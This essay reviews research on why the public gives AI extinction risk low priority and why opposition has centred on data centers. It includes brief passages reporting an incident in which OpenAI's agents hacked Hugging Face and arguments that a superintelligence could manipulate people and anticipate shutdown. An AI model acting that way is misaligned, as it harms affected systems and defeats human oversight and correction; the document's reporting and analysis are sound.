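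This bias is better supported than the others, but it applies only to people who accept that the growth will continue. Someone who expects AI companies to run short of money or electricity may predict slow progress without making an arithmetic mistake. A system's danger also does not rise in proportion to its computing power. The bias could explain why people think dangerous AI is further away than it is, but not why someone who expects it within a decade would still worry more about the cost of groceries.

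### The As-If Machine experiments

People engage more readily with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could supply a substitute for such experience. Users describe their circumstances, and the system writes the opening of a story in which some event disrupts their lives. They then continue the story themselves, and whenever they pause, the system suggests a few words that they can accept or ignore. Early users disliked being told how they felt, so the researchers instructed the system to leave thoughts and emotions to the user.

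The first experiment, with 1,007 adults, was about science funding. One group spent about six minutes writing about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training specialists. A second group read a ready-made story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy. A third used the same writing system as the first group for an unrelated story, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 adults, had the same design but was about a cyberattack on satellites, and its ready-made story came from a NATO workshop.

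Afterward, participants rated how relevant and imaginable the issue felt (the researchers call this closeness) and answered policy questions. The table shows the effect of co-writing in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Reading the vignette | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness | Writing an unrelated story | 0.80 | 0.90 |
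| Support for the policy | Reading the vignette | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | Writing an unrelated story | 0.10 (not statistically significant) | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.36 means the average co-writer felt closer to the issue than about 64% of those who read the vignette. Co-writing had almost the same effect on closeness in both experiments, but it changed policy opinions much more for satellites than for science funding.

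Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because more people had already made up their minds about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security over two years, and political ideology predicted people's opinions on it better. Co-writing raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the vignette among participants who knew little about science funding, but had almost no effect among the rest. This explanation is plausible, but some of the difference could also come from the policy questions, which the researchers changed between the experiments, partly because the first set had shifted opinions so little.

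Participants' comments show both why the method worked and where it failed. Many who wrote about satellites said they had not realized how much they depended on them, for instance to pay by card. The most common complaint in the satellite experiment was that the story was implausible, and one person called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. In the science experiment, about 13% of the comments on what had not worked mentioned this problem.

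Neither experiment was about AI risk. The result on closeness probably partly applies to AI risk, because it was so similar for two very different subjects and because people who disliked AI responded as strongly as everyone else. The effect on policy is harder to predict. By autumn 2026, AI was constantly in the news and Democrats were more worried about extinction than Republicans, so many people may already have had firm opinions, as they did about science funding.

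Extinction is also harder to turn into a personal story than an evening when the card reader fails, because nobody would be alive to experience the aftermath. Such a story would probably draw more complaints about "doomsday" too. Personal stories might suit a gradual loss of control better, since a writer could imagine applying for jobs, paying rent or appealing to a public office in a country that no longer needed human workers.

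Even if co-writing worked, it would not necessarily close the gap in attention. Participants answered questions immediately after writing, so the effects may have faded within days. In the satellite experiment, co-writing increased people's stated willingness to vote against politicians who would cut funding by 0.41 standard deviations compared with the vignette. But participants did not have to choose between satellites and the cost of living, and AI ranks low as an issue when people make that kind of choice.

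### Why the public's priorities may be reasonable

A voter can treat extinction by AI as a low priority without being biased. A higher power bill is certain, it arrives this month, and a state regulator can do something about it. Extinction by AI may never happen, the evidence for it is disputed, and it is unclear what an ordinary person could do to prevent it. Someone with little time for politics could reasonably focus on the power bill.

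Coleman and colleagues found that Americans make this kind of distinction. Asked who could meaningfully reduce the risk of extinction, participants rated governments 5.8 out of 7 on average and typical citizens 3.0. When participants ranked eight issues by importance, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transportation and car crashes.

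When Coleman and colleagues asked participants about extinction in isolation, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's "very highest priority". The median participant thought the world should spend 11% of its income on this and guessed that it spent 2%. As in the polls on voting, extinction seemed very important to people until they had to compare it with something else.

The same researchers asked how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve top priority. The median American answer was 30%, six times the median estimate of its likelihood. By their own standard, most participants were right not to make preventing it the top priority.

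It is unclear whether the threshold guides people's priorities. In one experiment, participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. This made the scale of extinction more obvious, and the median threshold fell from 20% to 9.5%, but participants did not give extinction higher priority over other issues. In another, participants took a 10- to 15-minute course on expected value, which multiplies how bad an outcome would be by its probability. Their priorities did not change either, and they gave lower estimates of the risk than people who had not taken the course. Coleman and colleagues suggest that priorities may be relatively fixed. People may also have moral reasons that the surveys did not measure, such as a duty to help people who are suffering now before protecting others from possible future harm.

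*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs several other arguments that skeptics have made in newspapers, interviews and blogs for concentrating on nearer problems. One is that AI endangers humanity only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, malice and poor regulation. Society already has good reasons to correct these failings, and doing so would also reduce the risk of extinction. Another is that humanity will have many chances to stop, because people would have to build a superintelligence, automate the economy that supplies it and perhaps give it access to weapons. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't simply notice the danger and turn the computers off.

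### Irreversible harm and the bar for concern

The main reply is that extinction can't be corrected afterward. Societies usually make technology safer by learning from accidents, but Swoboda and colleagues argue that if a superintelligence threatened human survival, humanity would probably have only one chance to respond correctly. They also doubt that people could intervene late, because a system far more intelligent than humans could earn money, manipulate people and anticipate an attempt to switch it off. The most promising opportunities to intervene come before anyone builds such a system, so people who plan to intervene can't wait until the danger is obvious. This argument depends on AI becoming as capable as the definition of superintelligence implies, and many skeptics don't accept that it will.

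In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that doubt about the danger is a poor reason to set it aside, because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching in cold weather. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 per launch, but its engineers thought the real figure was about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation is much safer, with roughly one serious accident for every 10 million flights. Price treats that rate as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that could threaten the whole species.

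Flights happen many times a day, while superintelligence might be created only once, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how low the threshold should be. But Price's argument does not depend on an exact figure. Price puts the burden of proof on those who want to dismiss the danger, because a mistake on their part would do far more harm than a mistake by those who worry. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* dismissed warnings about extinction as fearmongering. Price objects that they could not have had the expertise to be as certain as that dismissal required.

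A common objection to this reasoning, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if a tiny probability of an enormous disaster is enough to justify action, anyone can justify any demand by inventing a large enough disaster. Price accepts that this is a problem in general but replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

Experts disagree widely about those probabilities. In a 2023 survey cited by Coleman and colleagues, 80 experts on extinction risk gave a median estimate of 6% for the chance of extinction this century from all causes, including nuclear war and pandemics. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5% in 2021, and at more than 10% a year later. By contrast, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in 2024 that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative". Geoffrey Hinton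 and Yann LeCun shared computing's highest award for their work on the methods behind modern AI, yet they disagree so much about the risk that, as Swoboda and colleagues observe, at least one camp of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

These estimates are personal judgments, and AI has become far more capable since people made them. People who already fear extinction may also be more likely to become experts on it, which would raise the median. But these doubts don't make the risk negligible. If someone thinks there is a one in ten chance that experts who put the risk at 10% are right, and assumes there is no risk otherwise, their overall estimate is 1%.

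With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected 80 million deaths, even without counting future generations. A policy that cut the chance from 1% to 0.9% would save an expected eight million lives. By this measure, it would be eight times as valuable as a health program certain to save one million. If it cut the chance only to 0.99%, it would save an expected 800,000 lives, and the health program would be the better choice.

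The comparison therefore depends heavily on how much a policy would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured for any AI policy. This uncertainty is the best argument for the public's priorities, better than the claim that the risk is unproven. It is most convincing for individuals, who have one vote and little influence over AI companies. It is less convincing for governments, which can fund research into which policies would work. Most Americans would apparently support government action on the risk, since a large majority told Quinnipiac they favored independent safety standards for AI companies.

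## Which warnings move people, and do worries about AI compete?

People who want governments to reduce extinction risk disagree about whether to campaign on extinction. Some think more people would act if more heard the argument that AI could cause it. Others would rather campaign on jobs, children or electricity bills, and hope the resulting laws also make dangerous AI less likely. Researchers have begun to test which warnings work, and whether a warning about one danger makes people care less about another.

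### Short messages about six dangers

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages at random, and respondents picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

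A message's score depends on how often people pick it as best and how often as worst. A message picked equally often as both scores zero. This method, called maximum difference scaling, avoids a weakness of ordinary ratings, where respondents can call every message compelling. Each person saw each message about three times, which gave the researchers thousands of choices.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also did well, with little difference between wordings. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest positive score, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, but fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

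Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that extinction fails to motivate people because it involves no immediate personal stakes. But messages about a biological attack planned with AI did better, even though such an attack would also be a catastrophe unlike anything most respondents had experienced. The researchers suggest that global tensions at the time raised the score. Another possibility is that the unfamiliar cause of extinction puts people off more than its scale does. People already know what biological weapons do and who might use them, but to take a warning about extinction seriously, they have to believe that a machine could turn against humanity.

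The test's scores are relative, so one theme had to come last even if all six were persuasive. Respondents had to call some messages the least compelling, even if they would have signed a petition about every theme. Extinction's low score therefore shows that it is a weaker opening than jobs, but does not support Trippenbach and colleagues' description of it as "ineffective".

Respondents also only said what would move them and didn't have to act on it. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The highest-scoring theme might therefore make many people anxious but lead few of them to campaign.

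Short messages also put extinction at a disadvantage compared with jobs. One sentence about layoffs is enough for someone who knows what losing a job means, but the argument for extinction risk has several steps. None of the six themes was about data centers, electricity or the environment, so the test doesn't show how extinction compares with the AI issue on which Americans organized most in 2026.

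The researchers' interests probably did not distort the result much. They want more public campaigning on AI, but they say warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want those warnings to fail.

They also recommend targeting two audiences, which they found in Seismic's five-country survey by grouping people who gave similar answers to 15 questions. Tech-Positive Urbanites, about 20 million people, use AI heavily, fear for their own jobs and protest more often than average. World Guardians, about 31 million, are generally wealthier, slightly older and socially progressive. They feel fairly secure at work but worry about society, and 60% think AI has too little regulation. Both groups are politically active, so the choice makes sense. But the message test compared people by characteristics such as age, sex and vote, not by these groups, so it can't show which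 messages would move them. World Guardians already worry about threats as large as climate change and might respond to extinction warnings better than most people.

### Concern and willingness to act

An experiment can tell each group of people about only one danger, so that the dangers don't compete. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* describes plans for such a study by Social Change Lab, a British organization that researches protest movements. The researchers planned to record people's intentions and also their actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

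In March 2026, Social Change Lab published results from a study of 3,467 British adults. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study, so at least some of the willingness was genuine.

In Social Change Lab's index, AI-enabled warfare caused the greatest concern, but people were most willing to act on environmental harms. The Contentious Politics of AI Network, a group of researchers who follow opposition to AI, reports the finding about warfare in its *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) and infers that warfare is the harm most likely to prompt protests. The ranking for willingness to act does not support that inference. A person may find autonomous weapons terrifying but see no way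 to influence an army, whereas they can object to a planning application for a data center.

Extinction came last in two countries, in studies that used different methods, which makes the finding more credible than a single study would. But both studies took place before summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and gave campaigners a real incident to talk about.

### What to say first

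Some campaigners conclude that a campaign should begin with a harm people already recognize, rather than with extinction, and then ask for rules that would also apply to more dangerous systems. After a teenager's suicide linked to a chatbot, for example, a campaign could demand independent audits and safety testing before release. Such a campaign could also recruit people who reject the extinction argument and would refuse to join a movement built on it.

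One main objection, which Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge, is that the laws might address only the first harm, for instance by setting age limits on chatbots. The other is that the extinction argument works better on some audiences than on others. ControlAI, a three-person campaign group, used it to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to support AI safety measures publicly. A legislator in a meeting hears much more of the argument than a voter who sees one sentence.

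The research firm Engagious tested the order of arguments in focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The script began with present problems, such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophic risks and ended with proposals for regulation.

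In late July, the script backed its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face hack. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The risks that earlier groups had taken for speculation now seemed plausible to both conservatives and liberals.

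This suggests that beginning with present harms was not enough to make people believe in catastrophic ones, and that they also needed an example of AI doing something similar on a small scale. But Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds. It acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. Any of these changes could have helped. The summary also doesn't include scores or the number of participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

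Engagious also found in July that people supported all six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives disliked regulation in general but accepted specific measures. Some conservative men worried that rules would restrain America and not China, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement. A campaign may therefore be able to win support for a safety law without persuading anyone that AI could cause extinction, though that support may be shallow.

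### Hearing the whole argument

A short message can't show how people respond to the extinction argument at length. On March 11, 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections collected from colleagues. One was that language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have, because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

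*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third of respondents gave a higher estimate afterward, 7% gave a lower one, and the rest did not change theirs.

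| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their minds most, as one would expect if they learned something new from the event. The result for experts means little, because it comes from two people.

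The bigger difficulty is that the people who chose to attend were unusually willing to listen. Before Soares spoke, the median audience member put the risk at between 40% and 60%. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question, though theirs did not assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. Before the event, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

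The study also had no comparison group. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and if many of them left early because they were unconvinced, the true shift was smaller. Some people may have raised their answers because they knew what the speaker hoped for. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems. Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study. The results are decent evidence that an hour of argument can persuade some interested people. They don't show whether those people later did anything about the risk or considered it more important than the cost of living.

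An experiment with paid participants partly avoids self-selection, because people signed up for a study about AI rather than a talk about extinction. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. One excerpt compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterward, the readers thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence in safety testing.

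Alarming articles clearly worsened people's view of AI, but the evidence that they made readers more afraid of losing control of it, the danger extinction campaigners emphasize, was inconclusive. The researchers asked different questions about loss of control before and after the reading, and did the same for safety testing, so some of the measured change could come from the questions. The result on AI's effect on society is more reliable because that question stayed the same.

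The study's main purpose was to test critics' common claim that describing AI with words such as "think" and "decide" leads readers to overestimate machines and fear them for the wrong reasons. Another 718 people read explanatory articles that used either such words or neutral substitutes. For instance, some read that nobody understands how language models think, while others read that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them.

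Using human terms for AI made little or no difference to people's views, including on whether humans could lose control of it. Hou and colleagues point out that years of exposure could have effects that a single sitting does not. Still, campaigners probably gain or lose little by using such terms in any one article, and the content of the warning appears to matter much more.

### The finite pool of worry

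If warnings about extinction do persuade people, they might reduce concern for other causes. Climate researchers have studied this possibility for years under the name "finite pool of worry", an idea the psychologist Elke Weber applied to climate change in 2006. It holds that people can worry only so much, so when they worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. Someone who fears losing a job in a recession, for instance, might become less concerned about rising seas, even though the seas are rising as fast as before.

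The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a chance to test whether worries compete, because a new danger suddenly occupied almost everyone. Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues found that attention to climate change fell as attention to the virus rose, but they did not find that people became less worried about climate change. The difference between attention and worry matters for AI too, because people can fear two things for years but have limited time to read about them.

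The best-known version of this idea in the AI debate is the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of AI extinction draws attention away from harms AI does now. It became popular in 2023, after AI company leaders signed the statement on extinction. The *Nature* editorial that Price criticizes urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The computer scientist Timnit Gebru called the warnings a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. Melanie Mitchell told *El País* in 2024 that the focus on existential threats took attention away from more important problems.

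### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 people in February, May and June 2024. Half of the May participants were British, and all the others were American.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the manner of *The New York Times*.

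Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. The last column accounts for the researchers testing many hypotheses, some of which would appear to succeed by chance.

| Rating | Month | Scale | Effect | Statistically significant after correction |
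|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
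| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Most ratings for immediate harm also rose slightly, although only one increase was statistically significant. If worries competed, those ratings should have fallen. People may reason that a technology capable of destroying humanity could also spread misinformation or eliminate their jobs.

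The exception is that people in May rated the impact of immediate harms lower after reading about extinction. The distraction hypothesis predicts this, since a harm such as biased hiring may seem trivial compared with extinction. The effect did not appear in the larger June experiment, so it was probably due to chance. But the June participants were all American, so the result doesn't rule out an effect among British readers.

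In every group, people thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. This agrees with the message tests. But like extinction's last place in the Ipsos poll, it is not a sign that people neglect existential risk, because misinformation, one of the immediate harms, already exists.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument, welcomed the study and said he had been wrong. Hoes and Gilardi's participants read five short items once and answered straight away. They also rated each danger separately, so they could raise one score without lowering another. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, extinction seemed a top priority until people had to rank it against other issues. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that fear of extinction does not push out other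 fears about AI, but weaker evidence that the two don't compete when people decide what to campaign on.

### Does talk of nearer harms reduce concern about extinction?

Campaigners who care most about extinction have the opposite worry, that news about data centers, chatbots and layoffs may occupy people's attention and make extinction seem even more remote. The experiments on the distraction hypothesis don't settle this, because the way extinction warnings affect concern about other harms may differ from the way news of those harms affects concern about extinction. Thinking about extinction may bring other harms to mind, since it would include almost all of them, but a power bill doesn't obviously remind people of extinction.

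Hoes and Gilardi's design could test whether headlines about AI's immediate harms lower concern about extinction. They showed one group only those headlines, then asked it about existential risks too. But their article concentrates on the extinction headlines and reports no such test. The data are public, so other researchers could check.

The limited evidence does not suggest strong competition. When news of chatbot-linked suicides spread in August 2025, online searches for "AI extinction" rose slightly, and Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the rise to those stories. If nearer harms had crowded out extinction, those searches should have fallen. In the August round of the Engagious focus groups, participants heard about jobs, data centers and children first and still became alarmed about catastrophe. But no group heard about catastrophe without this introduction, so it may have increased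 their alarm, reduced it somewhat or made no difference.

Polling also shows that many people hold both concerns. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 73% of respondents were concerned about human survival and 72% opposed a nearby data center, so at least 45% must have held both views. The poll can't show how many would have been concerned about survival without a year of protests over data centers.

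People could also keep worrying about extinction but lose interest in acting on it. A voter who has helped block a data center may feel they have done their part about AI. None of these studies measured whether this happens.

### Competition for news, laws and money

Institutions' time, space and money are more limited than people's capacity to worry. A newspaper has one front page, a legislature has a fixed number of days in session, and a foundation can't spend the same dollar on two projects. One AI issue could therefore crowd out another in politics even if worrying about one never made anyone worry less about the other.

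Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this form of the hypothesis as the claim that talk of extinction has four effects that together divert effort from present harms: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions and argue for self-regulation, allows companies to steer debate toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet.

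They find little support for most of these links. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT can explain both the investment and the warnings. Executives have dominated policy debates in many industries without any talk of extinction, and tobacco and energy companies usually played down their products' dangers. Some AI executives also disliked the extinction warnings. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that speculation about the future should not crowd out immediate challenges.

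Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is not neutral. Uuk and his co-authors do concede that some choices involve a real conflict. Removing biased material from training data, for example, may reduce discrimination but do nothing to stop a system from seeking power, and a developer's staff have limited time for both.

Funding for groups that work on present harms continued after the 2023 warnings about extinction, according to Swoboda and colleagues, and online searches about AI ethics grew or held steady. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. But every kind of interest in AI was growing rapidly after ChatGPT, so these groups could have gained money and attention even if concern about extinction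 diverted some that they would otherwise have received. Nobody has measured what they would have received without the warnings.

Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit is the clearest example of extinction risk displacing other subjects. Three of its four discussions about risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organizers argued that other international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, since a climate summit also concentrates on global warming rather than the loss of local habitats. Even so, a group concerned with discrimination got less of the delegates' time than it might have at a summit with a different theme.

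American legislation from the same period shows no such pattern. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. In 2024, California's legislators found time to pass bills on both deepfakes and catastrophic risk. Governor Newsom signed several of the deepfake bills but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk, partly because it might burden the state's AI companies and partly because it ignored smaller systems that could also be dangerous.

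## Why did data centers become the main target of opposition to AI?

In the United States, a company that wants to build a large data center usually needs permission from a town, city or county. This gives people who are uneasy about AI, or just about the building, a chance to stop the project. People worried about extinction have no similar procedure, which explains much of the difference in political action between the two issues.

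### How a planned building becomes a political fight

A fight over a data center begins when a developer chooses a site and residents can see which houses are next door, which road the trucks will use and which fields will disappear. By June 2026, developers had more than 1,000 proposals pending across the country, according to Mural (2026), in *Harvard scholar*. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* cites Pew figures showing that two-thirds of planned data centers are in rural areas, while 87% of existing ones are in urban areas.

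Extinction risk from AI isn't concentrated in any one place. Companies train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen sites, according to Andy Masley, a blogger who writes about AI and the environment. But a person living beside one is no more likely to die in an AI catastrophe than a person living on another continent.

An application to build a data center also names a developer, so residents know whom to question, bargain with and blame. Responsibility for extinction risk is harder to assign because several companies are racing to build more powerful AI, and each can argue that if it stopped, a competitor would get ahead.

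The next step is a public hearing, which opponents of a data center can attend. People worried about extinction have no such meeting. WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026) shows residents booing and shouting at a hearing in Plymouth Township, Pennsylvania, in August 2026. In Orangeburg, New York, the planning board abruptly canceled its meeting about a proposed data center, and opponents rallied outside the town hall instead.

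The way officials handle a proposal can also create opponents. In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) analyzed 798 Reddit posts about data centers and more than 100,000 comments. About a third of the arguments against data centers concerned secrecy and disputes over how officials chose the sites. A resident with no view on AI may still resent learning about a project only after the council has discussed it privately.

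Officials then vote. Zoning rules limit what landowners can build in each part of a town, and a developer whose project doesn't fit them needs the council to change the rules or grant an exception. Where the rules don't mention data centers, some councils adopt a moratorium, a temporary ban, while they write new ones. Merrillville, Indiana, adopted a one-year moratorium to see how a neighboring data center turned out. In April 2026, a utility authority near Detroit paused approvals of water and sewer services for data centers for a year.

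Voters can also remove officials who approve a project. In Festus, Missouri, they voted out several council members in April 2026 for supporting a data center. In Georgia, where voters elect the commission that regulates utilities, anger about power bills helped Democrats win two of its five seats in 2025. Ruddock (2026) reported in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Democrats won a third seat in November 2026, which gave them control of the commission for the first time since 1996. Voters worried about extinction have no local official to remove, because the officials who might regulate advanced AI sit in state and national governments. Voters judge those officials mostly on other issues.

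Local governments have limited power over data centers. A 2025 West Virginia law weakened local zoning powers over data centers. Officials in Hood County, Texas, rejected a proposed moratorium after a state senator asked the attorney general to prevent it. Developers have also sued local governments that refused them permission.

### Who has a reason to organize

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups often fail to pursue interests that all their members share. If everyone gets the benefit whether or not they help, each person is better off leaving the work to others. Small groups organize more easily because each member has more at stake, can see that their own effort matters, and notices who isn't helping.

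The noise, traffic and loss of open land from a data center mainly affect its neighbors, while the people who use the AI may live anywhere. Jacobin's *Nobody Wants Data Centers in Their Backyard* (2026) calls the opposition entirely predictable, partly because data centers seem to offer nearby residents so little. Reducing extinction risk, by contrast, would benefit everyone, including people who did nothing to help.

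The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a University of Virginia survey of more than 3,200 adults, asked people who did not support a local data center what tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000. As a rough calculation, if a neighbor values stopping the project at that amount and thinks that speaking at the hearing will raise the chance of a refusal by one percentage point, going to the hearing is worth $100 to them.

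Now suppose someone values their own survival at $10 million and thinks an evening of campaigning will reduce the chance of extinction by one in a billion. Their stake is a thousand times the neighbor's, but the evening is worth only one cent to them.

For people who care about everyone else, an evening of campaigning is well worth it if it reduces the risk to eight billion people by one in a billion, because that saves an expected eight lives. So Olson's argument explains why self-interest alone won't produce a mass movement against extinction risk, but not why altruistic people stay away. They may doubt the danger, or doubt that campaigning reduces it at all.

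Neighbors, too, can leave the work to others, since a family that skips the hearing still benefits if the data center is refused. But people who take part get something that others don't, which Olson called a selective incentive. They meet their neighbors, and Masley suggests that some enjoy joining a fight against a common enemy.

A refusal can also give neighbors everything they wanted, even if the company builds in the next county instead, as Masley thinks usually happens. But moving the data center there achieves nothing for someone worried about extinction.

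### Sunbury, Manassas and Saline

Local protests can lead to lasting rules, as they did in Sunbury, a small city near Columbus, Ohio. Residents protested a proposed data center, and officials considered a moratorium only after seeing how many people objected, according to Mural. On November 3, 2026, the city's voters banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power, Trapnell (2026) reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*.

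That limit equals the electricity use of about 25,000 American homes, but 250 standard cabinets of AI chips would exceed it. Sunbury can therefore still accept a small data center, but not the giant ones AI companies want. The ban also covers future proposals, so opponents no longer have to fight each one separately.

Jessica Baker, a co-founder of the bipartisan group Conserve Ohio, told Ruddock that the Sunbury measure was one of several that passed with more than 70% of the vote. The group backed measures in ten Ohio cities and villages, and all ten passed.

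In Virginia, opponents defeated a much larger project, a plan for as many as 37 data centers near Manassas National Battlefield Park, the site of two Civil War battles. The county changed its zoning to allow the project and defended the change in court for years, until its board of supervisors gave up, according to The Spokesman-Review. In 2023, 69% of Virginia voters said they would be comfortable with a new data center in their community, but opinion across the state has since turned against data centers.

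Many residents of Saline Township, Michigan, opposed a $16 billion data center for Oracle and OpenAI, but with less success. Developers sued the township to overturn its zoning decision, and construction was under way by June 2026.

### How large the opposition is

Opposition to data centers grew quickly. Heatmap, a climate news outlet, has repeatedly asked American voters whether they would support or oppose a data center near where they live. In August 2025, about 43% supported one and 42% opposed it. The share opposed rose to about half in February 2026, seven in ten in May and 75% in August, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Heatmap asked the same question each time, so the increase did not come from a change in wording.

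Local opposition to AI data centers is unusually strong. Jones reported in May 2026 that 71% of people Gallup surveyed in March opposed an AI data center in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. By comparison, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant, and Gallup has never found more than 63% opposed to one since it began asking in 2001.

Other pollsters found much less opposition. Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, surveyed 6,872 registered voters in May and found slightly more support than opposition, Axios reported. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) describes a similar result from researchers at Harvard and MIT. A survey by Public First and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, found that opponents outnumbered supporters but were not a majority, according to Route Fifty's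 *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026).

| Survey, published in 2026 | Support | Oppose | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard and MIT | 40% | 32% | 28% |
| Milltown Partners | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Public First | 26% | 46% | 28% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 14% | 61% | 25% |
| Gallup | 27% | 71% | 2% |
| Heatmap, May | 21% | 71% | 8% |

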